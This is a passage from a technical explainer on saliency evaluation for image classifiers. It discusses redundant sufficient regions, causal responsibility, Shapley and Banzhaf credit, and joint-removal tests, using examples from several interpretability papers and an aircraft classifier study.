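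Under one rule, far fewer photographs contain several regions that are each enough for ConvNeXt than for ResNet-50, but under the other rule, slightly more do. Chockler and colleagues conclude that ConvNeXt needs few pixels to classify an image but many to do so confidently.

They also criticise the grid search for judging whether a region is sufficient only by the original class's probability, without requiring that class to rank first. If the class has a probability of 0.40 on the full image, a region that gives it 0.37 passes, even if the same region gives another class 0.50. When they reran the search on ResNet-50 with the threshold lowered from 0.9 to 0.01, the share of results in which the original class ranked first fell from 94% to 2%, and in one case that class ranked 831st out of 1,000.

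This is a good argument against low thresholds, but Shitole and colleagues used 0.9, where the problem is small. MultEX's default setting has the opposite weakness, because the top class out of a thousand can have a very low probability. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) gives the example of a photograph that ResNet-50 classifies as a washbasin with a probability of 0.6. A small set of its pixels is enough to make "washbasin" the top class, but with a probability of only 0.04. Such regions can also be fragile. In a photograph of a ladybird, adding at most 20 pixels from the same photograph to a sufficient set changed the predicted class to a young newt.

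The right threshold for interpreting a removal test depends on what the test measures. For the flip rate, a spare region only has to keep the class ranked first, while for the drop in probability, the 90% requirement is a closer match. Neither threshold reproduces the test exactly, because a search for sufficient regions masks the whole background and removing a single region leaves it in place.

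With the 90% requirement, the grid search found two or more sufficient regions in 28% of photographs for ConvNeXt and 10% for the transformer, about twice MultEX's shares. For ConvNeXt, the original class ranked first in nearly all of the grid search's results, so the grid search's looser definition can't explain much of the difference. A likelier reason is that MultEX uses a circular searchlight, which suits evidence that is all in one place, while the grid search can combine patches from across the image. Chockler and colleagues acknowledge that MultEX can have trouble with regions made of separate pieces.

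### The tennis player's shorts

One photograph in the MultEX paper shows a tennis player, and ResNet-50 classifies it as "racket". MultEX found three sufficient regions. Two include part of the racket, and each gives the class a probability of about 0.23. The third, a piece of the player's shorts, gives it 0.25.

Perhaps the network has learned that tennis clothes and rackets tend to appear together. A saliency map that marked only the racket would look correct to a person but would miss another region that is enough by itself. A tester who covered the racket and saw no change might then conclude that the map had marked the wrong object, when it was only incomplete. Chockler and colleagues use this case to argue for looking for more than one region, because a tool that stopped at the first would probably have missed the error.

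The score for the shorts could also be an artifact of the masking. The training images don't include pieces of white cloth on a blank background, and 0.25 is not a confident prediction. But the same objection applies to the two pieces of racket, which scored no higher under the same conditions.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

A classifier's prediction can survive the removal of a region even when no other region is enough on its own. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, distinguish two ways a prediction can survive such a removal. A disjunctive network needs only a few patches for a confident prediction, and any of several combinations will do, much like a logical OR. A compositional network builds its confidence from many patches at once, and losing a few of them lowers that confidence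 only slightly.

To identify compositional networks, the group ran the grid search on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, using a blurred copy of each image as the mask. They then deleted patches from each sufficient set one at a time, as long as the class kept at least half its full-image probability. They counted the smaller sets that met this threshold, which they call sub-explanations. A high count indicates a compositional network.

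| Network | Sufficient sets per image | Patches per set | Sub-explanations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ConvNeXt-T (convolutional) | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

The older convolutional networks had a few hundred sub-explanations per image, while the ordinary transformers had thousands. ConvNeXt resembled the transformers in this respect, although its sufficient sets were small. Training DeiT-S to imitate a convolutional network, a form of distillation, moved it most of the way towards the convolutional pattern.

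The main cause was normalization, a step that rescales the activations inside a network, rather than convolution or attention. Batch normalization, common in older convolutional networks, rescales each feature channel separately, while the layer normalization used in transformers works across channels. When Jiang and colleagues put batch normalization into variants of ConvNeXt and Swin, the number of sub-explanations fell by nearly 80%, from 3,090 to 673 for ConvNeXt and from 4,276 to 943 for Swin. They suggest that batch normalization lets a few very active channels dominate the prediction.

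Covering one region can leave the score almost unchanged in either kind of network. Another combination of patches is still enough in a disjunctive network, while the covered region in a compositional network is only one of many that contribute to the score, like each of the four regions that added 1 to the airliner's margin.

The sufficient sets counted in the table can share up to half their patches, so the counts are not comparable with those from MultEX. The distilled DeiT-S had about ten sets of nearly six patches each, which would need almost 60 patches without overlap, and the grid has only 49. The counts are also averages, and the number of sets varied a lot between photographs. Most photographs had few, but the distilled DeiT-S had 50 for a photograph of a school bus and for one of a water tower.

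The sub-explanation counts depend heavily on the mask. Replacing the blur with plain grey cut Swin-T's count from 7,268 to 1,374 and ConvNeXt's from 5,360 to 769, but ResNet-50's only from 297 to 234. The order of the networks was similar, but much of the apparent gap between them came from how they handle a blurred background.

### Newer networks and medical images

For the most recent of these networks, we have good figures on the size of sufficient regions but not on their number. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) used the same kind of responsibility map to find one very small sufficient set of pixels per image for 15 networks, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

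| Family | Average share of the image needed |
|---|---|
| EVA (large transformers) | 5–7% |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 5–8% |
| ViT | 10–16% |
| ResNet-152 | 13–14% |
| Inception (older convolutional) | 23–25% |

The networks often relied on different parts of the same photograph. On a scale from 0 (no shared pixels) to 1 (identical sets), the average overlap between the best networks of any two families was between 0.14 and 0.30. In a photograph of a seashell, the pixels that ResNet-152 needed were far from those that the other networks needed.

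This is evidence of redundancy in the sense that the photograph contains several regions from which *some* network can recognise the shell. But a removal test involves one network, and the ResNet's region may be useless to the others. Redundancy is more feasible when the sets are small, because an image has room for up to 20 separate regions of 5% but only four of 25%. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake leave the search for several regions per network to future work.

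Medical images may be less likely to contain several regions that are each enough. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, applied the same tool to classifiers of brain scans and skin lesions, and mention in passing that multiple explanations "do not occur in our datasets". They give no counts or search settings, so this is weak evidence. It is plausible, though, because a scan with a single tumour offers fewer alternatives than a photograph of a bus, at least if the classifier relies on the tumour. The ImageNet prevalence figures shouldn't be applied to other kinds of image without a new search.

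### Do the regions look alike?

The airliner photograph would count as having two sufficient regions whether they were two stretches of windows or the windows and the tail. None of the prevalence figures separate look-alike regions from different kinds of evidence, so they don't show how often a photograph has a second copy of the same evidence. The tennis photograph has both look-alike regions and different kinds of evidence, since two of its regions include the racket and one shows the shorts.

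The counts can also miss regions that look alike. Shitole and colleagues describe a seashore photograph that VGG misclassified as a shopping cart because of a fence, whose reflection was also in the image. The probability of "shopping cart" was over 83% with both visible and 52% with only the fence. The reflection was not enough by itself. Although the fence and its reflection look similar and support the same class, the search counts them together as one sufficient region because neither reaches the threshold alone. It could miss the airliner's windows in the same way if one group of ten windows was not enough to identify the plane.

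Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, come closest to recording what the regions contain. They find several sufficient regions in each photograph, again with a 90% threshold, and label the pieces of each region by matching them to similar photographs in which people have marked the parts. A region might be labeled "head, wing, beak", for example. Two separate regions in one photograph with the same labels might look alike, while regions labeled "head" and "tail" would point to different evidence. They use the labels to find a short list of part combinations that covers as many photographs of a class as possible, but do not compare the regions within each photograph. This comparison looks feasible, since the automatic labels were right for 84% of the pieces on average and for 90% in photographs of airliners. However, labels like "wing"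 would be too coarse to show whether two regions match in the features that the classifier uses.

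## Is a region important if the prediction survives its removal?

When any one of several regions is enough for a prediction, "important" can mean either necessary or sufficient. A region is necessary if removing it from the full image changes the prediction, and sufficient if masking everything else leaves the prediction unchanged. Removing a single region tests only whether that region is necessary.

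Suppose any one of the airliner's four groups of windows is enough for the label "airliner", but the rest of the plane alone is not. Each group is sufficient but not necessary, because the other three remain when it is removed. The classifier loses the label only when all four groups are removed, so only together do they form a necessary set. If a classifier instead returns "airliner" only when the image contains both windows and a tail fin, each is necessary but neither is sufficient.

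### Causes that make no difference alone

Ordinary events raise the same difficulty. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) describes two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest, where one match is enough to start a fire. Under the "but-for" test, something is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. The forest would still have burned without just one of the matches, so neither match passes the test and the fire seems to have no cause.

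The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual cause" that avoids this result. In the version Chockler and Halpern use, a set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions.

1. The facts and the outcome both occurred.
2. Changing those facts would have prevented the outcome, possibly while we hold some other facts as they actually were.
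3. No smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

The two matches together meet all three conditions, but neither does alone. If both matches had been needed to start a fire, each would have been an actual cause by itself, because removing either would have prevented the fire.

Holding other facts fixed matters only when one fact influences another, and covering one pixel in an image doesn't change the other pixels. (It may change scores at other positions inside the network, but the definition concerns only the pixels and the predicted class.) An actual cause of a classification is therefore a minimal necessary set of pixels. Kelly and Chockler also follow Halpern's convention that any part of a cause counts as a cause. Under that convention, each group of windows is a cause of the label "airliner", even though removing that group alone doesn't change the label.

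### Four rules for giving credit

Calling each group a cause doesn't measure how much it matters when there are three others. To compare some rules that do, let v be 1 when the classifier returns the original class and 0 otherwise. The photograph contains m regions, any one of which is enough for the classifier to return that class, and the rest of the image stays visible. So v is 1 if at least one of the m regions is visible, and 0 if the tester has covered them all.

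Under single removal, a region's credit is v with everything visible minus v with that region covered. If m is 2 or more, covering one region leaves another visible, so the credit is 1 − 1 = 0. Each of the four groups of windows gets 0, and if the tester adds up these credits, the whole row also gets 0.

In MultEX, Chockler and colleagues score a region's causal responsibility as 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest actual cause that contains the region. Here the only actual cause is the full set of m regions, so each region scores 1/m. With four groups of windows, each group scores 1/4.

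The Shapley value was designed to divide a team's winnings among its players. The tester covers all m regions, uncovers them one at a time in a random order, and credits each with the change in v when it appears. Here the first region to appear always restores the class and the later ones add nothing. Four regions have 24 possible orders, and each region comes first in six of them, so its average credit is 6/24, or 1/4. The general formula is:

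credit of region i = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

S runs over every set of the other regions, and |S| is the number of regions in S. The difference in v is 1 for the empty set and 0 for every other set, so the only remaining term is 0! × (m − 1)!/m!, which equals 1/m.

The Banzhaf value uses no random order and gives every combination of the other regions equal weight. It is the chance that a region decides the class when a separate coin toss determines whether each other region is visible. The region is decisive only when all m − 1 others are hidden, which is one of 2^(m−1) combinations, so its credit is 1/2^(m−1). With four groups of windows, each group gets 1/8.

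| Regions that are each enough (m) | Single removal | Causal responsibility | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

The regions' Shapley values add up to the difference between the classifier's output with all regions shown and its output with none shown, which is 1 here. The Banzhaf values add up to 0.5 for four regions and only 0.02 for ten.

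Responsibility and the Shapley value agree in this table only because the regions are interchangeable. Suppose instead that the prediction survives if either the tail fin or both of two groups of windows remain. Single removal still gives all three regions a score of 0. Changing the class requires removing the tail fin and one of the groups, so each region has a responsibility of 1/2. The Shapley value is 2/3 for the tail fin, which restores the class in four of the six possible orders when regions are added back one at a time, and 1/6 for each group.

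### Interchangeable or jointly needed?

In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) rank pixels by another measure, sufficient responsibility, in the tool ReX. This measure is also 1/k, but it starts from a blank image, and k is the size of the smallest sufficient region that contains the pixel and no unneeded pixels. If we treat each group of windows as one unit, every group has a sufficient responsibility of 1, because it can restore the class alone.

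The next table compares the four groups with the opposite case, in which the classifier returns "airliner" only when all four are visible.

| Rule | Any one of the four is enough | The classifier needs all four |
|---|---|---|
| Single removal | 0 | 1 |
| Causal responsibility | 1/4 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Sufficient responsibility | 1 | 1/4 |

Each of the four groups has a Shapley value of 1/4 whether any one of them is enough for the class or the classifier needs all four. When it needs all four, the last group to appear restores the class instead of the first, and each group comes last in a quarter of the orders. The Banzhaf value doesn't distinguish the two cases either. Removing a single region is therefore still useful alongside a Shapley value. If a region has a substantial Shapley value but removing it changes almost nothing, other regions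 can probably stand in for it.

### Why a necessary set must touch every sufficient region

The examples so far assume a particular way of combining evidence, but Kelly and Chockler prove a more general result for monotonic classifiers. A classifier is monotonic if, once it assigns the original class to a partly covered image, uncovering more of the image never changes that class. For such a classifier, every necessary set shares at least one pixel with every sufficient region.

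1. Take any sufficient region S. With only S visible, the classifier returns the original class.
2. Take any necessary set N. With N covered and everything else visible, the classifier returns a different class.
3. Suppose S and N have no pixel in common. Covering N then leaves all of S visible.
4. The image in step 2 therefore shows S, and perhaps more. Because the classifier is monotonic, it must return the original class for this image.
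5. This contradicts step 2, so S and N must share a pixel.

If a photograph has m sufficient regions that don't overlap, a necessary set must contain at least one pixel from each. If each removal touches only one of these regions, changing the class takes at least m removals. So when m is two or more, a single such removal can't change the prediction, however good the saliency map is.

A prediction can also stay the same after a single removal when all of a photograph's sufficient regions overlap one another. Suppose the classifier needs any two of three groups of windows to predict the class. Any two sufficient regions then share at least one group, so a search for non-overlapping regions would find only one. Removing that whole region would change the predicted class, but removing one group would not. Covering part of the region may therefore have no effect in many of the photographs where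 searches found only one.

A starfish photograph in the ReX paper is a real case with m = 4. Chockler and colleagues found four peaks in its responsibility map and extracted a separate sufficient region from each. The area under the insertion curve, relative to the original probability, was 0.97, which suggests a good map. But the area under the deletion curve was 0.32, compared with 0.10 for a bison photograph whose map had only one peak. They argue that the starfish's deletion score is high because it takes time to delete all four peaks, and that deletion scores are not a robust measure of an explanation's quality.

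Two photographs can't show how often redundancy causes a high deletion score, but the paper's averages for ResNet-50 on ImageNet show that a method can do worse on deletion and better on sufficiency. GradientSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients, had the best (lowest) deletion score, 0.098, but its highest-ranked pixels had to fill 29% of the image before the classifier returned the original class. ReX scored 0.340 on deletion but needed only 3%.

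### The ladybird and the newt

Real classifiers are not monotonic. In Kelly and Chockler's ladybird photograph, uncovering a few pixels beyond a sufficient region changes the label from ladybird to young newt, and uncovering the rest changes it back.

This can happen because the label depends on which of 1,000 logits is highest, and uncovering more pixels can raise another class's logit more than that of the current top class. Suppose a small piece of the airliner photograph gives logits of 1.2 for airliner and 1.1 for freighter. Uncovering some bare fuselage might add 0.1 to the first and 0.4 to the second, making "freighter" the top class until more windows appear. The label is especially easy to change when a sufficient region gives it only a narrow lead. A mostly blank image is also unlike the photographs in the training set, so the classifier may respond to it erratically.

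The ladybird photograph is a counterexample to step 4 of the proof. Let S be the pixels that are enough for the classifier to predict "ladybird", and let N be everything in the photograph except S and the few added pixels. Covering N leaves only S and the added pixels, which the classifier labels a newt. N is therefore a necessary set, but it shares no pixels with S.

A tester therefore can't assume that changing the class will take at least m removals. Covering one of two sufficient regions could change it even though the other is still visible. We can't tell from the ladybird example how often this happens in ordinary removal tests, because nearly all of its image is blank, whereas a single removal leaves most of the photograph in place.

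Kelly and Chockler also prove a version of the result that holds for every classifier. It requires a stricter kind of sufficient region, one for which the classifier predicts the same class no matter which pixels outside the region are covered. The ladybird pixels fail that requirement. Testing a region exhaustively is impractical, because the n pixels outside it can be covered or visible in 2^n combinations.

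### Sets that are both sufficient and necessary

A sufficient region may leave out other copies of the evidence, and a necessary set may not be enough to produce the class. Kelly and Chockler therefore define a complete set, which must be both sufficient and necessary. If each of the four groups of windows is enough on its own, a complete set must include all four. A stricter version must also give the class the same probability as the full image.

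They computed these sets for ResNet-50, MobileNet (a small convolutional network) and Swin-T (a transformer), on photographs from three standard collections, including about 4,000 from ImageNet.

1. ReX ranks the pixels by responsibility.
2. The program adds pixels to a blank image in that order and, at the same time, removes them from a copy of the photograph.
3. When the first image gets the original class, the pixels added so far form a sufficient region.
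4. The program continues until the second image has lost the class and the first has at least the original probability. The pixels added by then form a complete set.
5. It then adds "adjustment pixels" until the probability matches that of the full photograph to four decimal places.

Across the three networks and collections, sufficient regions averaged about 4% of the image, while the strictest sets averaged about 53%. The size of the sufficient regions depends heavily on how the pixels are ranked. They averaged 14% with a ranking from LIME, which fits a simple model to many masked copies of an image. With Grad-CAM, they averaged about 5% on ResNet-50 but 61% on Swin-T. The strictest sets varied much less in size, averaging 54% with LIME and 59% with Grad-CAM.

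The 53% can include pixels that lower the class's probability, so it isn't the share of an image that supports the class. The washbasin photograph has a probability of 0.6, but the complete set gives "washbasin" a probability of 0.757. The program then had to add pixels that lowered the probability, and the final set filled 82% of the image. The search also follows a fixed ranking and never discards surplus pixels, so smaller sets may exist. Still, the gap between 4% and 53% is large enough to show that a small sufficient region leaves out much of what determines the original probability.

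Covering a complete set often changes the label to a closely related one, such as from ladybird to leaf beetle, or from colobus to guenon, another monkey. The covered pixels around the colobus's muzzle were necessary to distinguish one kind of monkey from another, but the rest of the photograph was still enough for the classifier to choose a monkey label. Whether a region is necessary therefore depends partly on which other classes are available. For example, the airliner's windows would matter less if "freighter" were not one of the labels.

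### Should copies share the credit?

Researchers disagree about how much credit a duplicated feature should get. Two recent papers take opposite sides, mainly using data other than images.

In *TempShap*, Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) argue for sharing credit between redundant inputs. Their method computes Shapley values for forecasting models, treating each variable at each time step as a separate input. In one synthetic test, two variables were equally noisy copies of a signal that determined the target, and six others were noise. They measured how much removing both copies worsened the forecast, which they call the pair's joint value, and compared it with the total credit each method gave the pair.

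| Correlation between the copies | Credit from Shapley values | Credit from single removal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 104% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 109% | 42% |
| 0.20 | 72% | 84% |

At a correlation of 0.20, the results varied too much between runs to distinguish the two methods. With strong duplication, removing only one of the pair missed about half of their joint value.

Removing one copy at a time still detected some of the pair's importance, probably because neither copy fully replaced the other in the model. Suppose the model averages the two copies. Removing one halves the signal's contribution to the forecast. Because the test measures squared error, this raises the error by a quarter as much as removing both, so the two single removals together account for half of the pair's importance. If either copy had been enough by itself, as with the windows, single removals would have measured no importance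 for the pair.

Zhao and colleagues share credit between copies so that the scores account for what the copies contribute together. Otherwise, both copies rank too low. When they replaced deleted values with their averages, deleting inputs in order of their Shapley values harmed the forecast earlier than deleting them in order of the drop each caused when deleted alone, in 26 of 27 runs on real forecasting data. When they estimated the deleted values from the remaining inputs, the Shapley order did so in only 11 of 27 runs, perhaps because the surviving copy helps to reconstruct the deleted one.

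The Shapley values of a pair of inputs don't always add up to the pair's joint value either, because the rule fixes only the total across all inputs. When Zhao and colleagues treated each variable's whole history as one input, the pair's Shapley values added up to 347% of its joint value.

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, are concerned with stability. If a dataset already records temperature in Celsius, adding a Fahrenheit column shouldn't change which factor an explanation presents as important. They favour a score called MCIR, which rewards a feature only for what it adds to the features most correlated with it:

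score = unique information / (unique information + joint information)

Unique information is the information about the output that a feature provides but its correlated neighbours don't. Joint information is what the feature and those neighbours provide together. A near-duplicate has almost no unique information, so its score approaches zero. Sengupta and colleagues contrast this with methods that split credit between copies. In their test on activity data with a duplicated sensor channel, DeepLIFT scored the original at 0.38 and the copy at 0.36.

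The formula gives each copy a score near zero because the other duplicates it, even if the pair carries all the useful information. Removing one copy at a time has the same problem. The pair's importance shows up only if we score the two copies as one feature, or delete one and score the other again.

Both approaches conflict with another requirement in the same paper, that merging two perfect duplicates should leave the remaining feature's score unchanged. With sharing, the score would rise from 1/2 to 1, and with the MCIR formula it would rise from zero to a positive number. A rule that gives each copy full credit, as sufficient responsibility does for the windows, would meet the requirement. Sengupta and colleagues report perfect stability for MCIR, but they assign that result by construction, so it isn't independent evidence for the score.

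The two sides answer different questions. Sharing divides the credit for a joint effect among the copies. Unique information measures what we would lose by dropping one copy and keeping the rest, which helps an engineer decide whether a sensor is worth its cost. One of the four groups of windows gets 1/4 by the first measure and 0 by the second, and both are correct. The first is more useful for judging a saliency map that highlights the windows, because giving every group 0 would make the map look wrong about all of them, even though covering all four would change the label.

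Sharing credit also has a drawback, because each region's share depends on how finely the tester divides the image. Four groups of windows get 1/4 each. If any single window were enough for the prediction, forty separate windows would get 1/40 each, and such small shares could be mistaken for evidence that the classifier barely used the windows. The row's total would be 1 in both cases, so a score for all the windows together is easier to interpret than a score for any one of them.

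## What happens when all the similar regions are removed together?

In joint removal, the tester covers all the similar regions at once, such as the airliner's four groups of windows, and compares the drop in the classifier's score with the drops from covering each region alone. Rerunning the classifier is easy, but it is harder to decide which regions count as similar and to check that the drop comes from losing their evidence and not just from hiding more of the picture.

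### Finding the regions that match

Two regions count as similar here if the classifier represents them similarly, which may not match how similar they look to a person. The tester can check this by comparing the classifier's features for the two regions.

1. Run the classifier on the intact image and save the feature vector of each grid cell in a late layer. For the classifier in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, this gives 49 vectors of 768 numbers each.
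2. Compare the vector of the region under test with every other cell's vector. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
3. Select every cell whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Alternatively, sort the vectors into clusters and select the whole cluster that contains the region under test.
4. Mask all the selected cells together, using the same replacement as for single removal, and run the classifier again.
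5. Repeat step 4 with random regions of the same total area and shape.

In symbols:

joint drop = f(x) − f(x with all the selected regions replaced)

Suppose the tester starts from one of the airliner's four window cells. The other three have similarities to it of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.90, and the next most similar cell, which contains cockpit windows, scores 0.62. Any threshold between 0.62 and 0.90 selects the same four cells. In a prototype network, the tester can skip comparing cells with each other, because the local scores already measure how well each cell matches the prototype.

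Some evidence suggests that distances between feature vectors can identify regions that look alike. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, cut photographs into segments and clustered them by their position in a network's feature space. They showed 30 people sets of six images and asked which one didn't belong. People answered 99% of these questions correctly for the automatic clusters and 97% for groups that humans had labeled. However, the researchers had already removed outliers from the clusters, so using a distance threshold alone may give messier results.

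Vision transformers need more care because attention can spread information about the whole plane to every patch. The vectors for a wing and a window may then be similar because both contain information about the plane. An earlier layer, where less mixing has occurred, may separate the wing and window vectors better.

### Random regions of the same size and shape

Covering four cells hides four times as much of the image as covering one, so a larger drop is not surprising. The random regions in step 5 show how much of the drop to expect from area alone. The shape of these regions also matters, because a long strip cuts through a plane's outline in a way that four scattered squares do not.

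The simplest control is to move the same mask elsewhere. If the four window cells form a horizontal strip, the strip fits in four positions in each of the grid's seven rows, so the six rows without windows provide 24 controls. If the windows were no different from the other strips, masking them would have a 1 in 25 chance of producing the largest drop.

Many of those strips would cover only sky or tarmac, so covering the windows could easily lower the margin more than they do. A stricter control covers other parts of the plane, such as four cells of wing and lower fuselage. If that lowers the margin as much as covering the windows does, the classifier depends on a good part of the plane being visible, not on the windows in particular.

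### From one copy to all of them

The tester can also remove one region, then two, and so on until none are left, and plot the drop in the margin at each step. The table shows these drops for three invented classifiers. Removing all four groups of windows lowers the margin by 4 for each one.

| Groups removed | Any one is enough | Each adds the same amount | All four are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
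| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of the four single drops | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Interaction | +4 | 0 | −12 |

The last row compares the joint drop with the single drops:

interaction = joint drop − sum of the single drops

A positive interaction means that removing the regions together causes a larger drop than the sum of the drops from removing each one alone, so at least some of the regions can substitute for others. A negative interaction means that the regions depend on one another, so removing one already causes much of the joint drop. An interaction of zero is ambiguous because it also occurs when the classifier uses none of the four regions, but in that case the joint drop is zero too.

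If the copies are not equally good, the curve depends on the order of removal, as it did for the earlier prototype network with maximum pooling. The interaction doesn't depend on the order because its formula uses only the single drops and the joint drop. For that network's margin, the interaction is 6.60, which is the joint drop of 6.75 minus the single drops' total of 0.15. With four regions, a tester can try all 16 combinations. With ten regions there are 1,024 combinations, so testing a few random orders is more practical.

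### What a positive interaction shows

The interaction depends on which output the tester measures. In the earlier two-class example, the margin was 3.5 and each of four regions contributed 1 to it, so the interaction measured in the margin is zero. In the probability, the four single drops of 0.047 add up to about 0.19, but the joint drop is 0.59, which gives an interaction of about +0.40. All of this interaction comes from the flat part of the softmax curve. It shows that the decision can stay the same when any one region is removed, but not that the regions duplicate each other's contribution, so the margin is the better measure for finding duplication.

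Opposite effects can also cancel when a single interaction is computed for all the regions. Suppose either of two engines is enough to add 2 to the margin, while the tail fin and the cockpit add 2 only when both are visible. Covering one engine has no effect, and covering both lowers the margin by 2. Covering the fin or the cockpit alone lowers it by 2, and covering both also lowers it by 2. The engines' interaction is +2 and the other pair's is −2, so the interaction for all four regions is zero. Testing regions in pairs is more informative when they are not all of the same kind.

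Finally, a large mask can disrupt the prediction more than its parts do in total, even where there are no similar regions. The tester should therefore also calculate the interaction for the random regions and compare it with the interaction for the similar ones.

### Blurring blocks in aircraft photographs

The aircraft study comes close to this procedure. It used ConvNeXt-Tiny, which identified the aircraft family correctly in 92.2% of test images. For each of eight features with a recognisable theme, such as landing gear or windows, the study took the 50 patches where the feature was most active. It blurred each patch alone and then the 3 by 3 block around it, and did the same with a random patch from the same image. The results are averages over the eight features.

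| | Selected patch | Random patch | Block around selected patch | Block around random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in the correct class's logit | 0.478 | 0.080 | 4.503 | 1.074 |
| Drop in its margin | 0.623 | 0.110 | 4.909 | 1.106 |
| Drop in its probability | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.321 | 0.060 |
| Flip rate | 1.5% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 4.5% |

Removing the selected patch flipped the prediction in 6 of the 400 cases, compared with 88 for the block around it and 18 for a random block. A tester who removed only single patches might have concluded that these regions hardly mattered. The higher count for the surrounding blocks shows that they did, and area alone can't explain it because random blocks flipped far fewer predictions.

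However, the study doesn't show how much of this is redundancy. Removing the nine-patch block lowered the logit by 4.503. To calculate the interaction, we would have to subtract the drop from removing each patch alone, but the study measured only one of these drops, which was 0.478. The interaction is probably between 0.2 and 3.4. It would be 0.2 if each of the other eight patches also lowered the logit by 0.478, and 3.4 if each lowered it by 0.080, like a random patch.

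Blurring the random blocks also lowered the logit by more than the total for nine random patches blurred separately (1.074, compared with 0.72). So any large blur seems to produce some positive interaction.

A block can also miss some of the similar regions and cover unrelated ones. In the airliner example, a block centred on one of the four window cells would cover at most three of them, along with six cells showing other things. Under maximum pooling, the remaining window cell would keep the image-level window score high. To remove all the similar regions together, one would blur every patch where the feature is strongly active, however far apart the patches are, and leave the rest unchanged.

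The random blocks are imperfect controls in two ways. First, they can be centred on any patch except the selected one. When the selected patch is in the middle of the grid, blocks centred on half of the other 48 patches overlap the block around it, which makes the controls too damaging. Second, blocks at the image border are cut off, down to four patches in a corner, which makes some of the controls too mild.

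### The windows of business jets

One of the eight features responded mainly to fuselage windows on business jets, and 90% of its top patches came from Gulfstream aircraft. Its results illustrate how removing only one region can mislead.

| | Selected patch | Random patch | Block around selected patch | Block around random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit drop | 0.269 | 0.129 | 4.221 | 1.240 |
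| Margin drop | 0.428 | 0.189 | 5.088 | 1.297 |
| Probability drop | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.321 | 0.080 |
| Flip rate | 0% | 2% | 16% | 6% |

Blurring a patch of windows lowered the probability less than blurring a random patch did, but blurring the block lowered it four times as much as blurring a random block. This reversal is less dramatic than it looks, because blurring the patch of windows already lowered the logit and the margin about twice as much as blurring a random patch did. The odd probability result may come from a single case. An average drop of 0.020 over 50 cases adds up to 1.0, and one of the random blurs changed the predicted class. If that blur took the classifier from near certainty in the right class to near certainty in a wrong one, it would account for almost the whole average.

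This feature also provides better evidence of redundancy than the overall averages do. Removing the block lowered the logit by 4.221, well above 2.42, which is nine times the drop of 0.269 from removing the selected patch alone. Even if every patch in the block mattered as much as the selected one, the interaction would be about +1.8. The same calculation for the random blocks gives only about +0.1. A feature for the landing gear of the Dash 8, a propeller plane, shows a similar gap of +2.7. The feature for windows on commercial airliners shows no such gap, since removing its block lowered the logit by slightly less than nine times the single-patch drop.

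The copies may not be separate windows, though. Blurring the selected patch lowered the business-jet feature's activation at that position by 0.132, while blurring the block lowered it by 1.625, about twelve times as much. The single blur barely weakened the feature even in its own cell, probably because the surrounding pixels also contribute to that cell's score. This is a different form of redundancy from having a second row of windows elsewhere in the image.

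### Switching off a feature everywhere

Blurring doesn't show which internal features lost their input, so the aircraft study also changed the features directly. Its sparse autoencoder turns the 768 numbers in each cell into 8,192 features, most of them inactive, and can turn these back into the original numbers with little loss. To remove a feature, the study set it to zero, converted the features back and ran the rest of the classifier. It measured each drop against a run with the same conversion but nothing removed, so conversion errors don't count as effects of the feature.

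Setting a feature to zero in all 49 cells leaves no copy of it elsewhere in the image, yet the logit fell by only 0.098 on average and no prediction changed. The margin fell by 0.113 on average, and by only 0.352 for the strongest of the eight features, which responded to the wings and engines of the Boeing 747. Redundancy between places therefore doesn't fully explain why the predictions held, because if it did, we would expect removing every copy to have a large effect.

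The likely explanation is that many features support the same class. Blurring a block around the selected patch lowered the margin by 4.909, equal to the combined contribution of about 43 features at 0.113 each. The blur affects every feature that depends on those pixels, whereas zeroing removes only one feature. A row of windows may activate several features at once, such as one for the windows, one for the length of the fuselage and one for the paint around the windows.

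The features probably add to one another's evidence rather than acting as backups that switch on when another is removed. Only pooling and the last classifier layers come after the point of removal, so one feature has little opportunity to compensate for another. The small drop from removing a feature is therefore close to that feature's direct contribution, and the prediction survives because the others still provide more than enough evidence. These eight features may also matter less than most, since they were chosen by hand for being recognisable and varied.

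A tester can also remove features jointly. The tester picks a group of features that support the same class, sets them all to zero in every cell, and compares the resulting drop with the drops from removing each feature alone. The study suggests removing groups of related features as future work. On a photograph of a Boeing 737, for example, a tester could remove two features from the study's list, one for landing gear and one for airliner windows. All 50 top patches for the landing-gear feature show 737s, as do 78% of those for the airliner-window feature.

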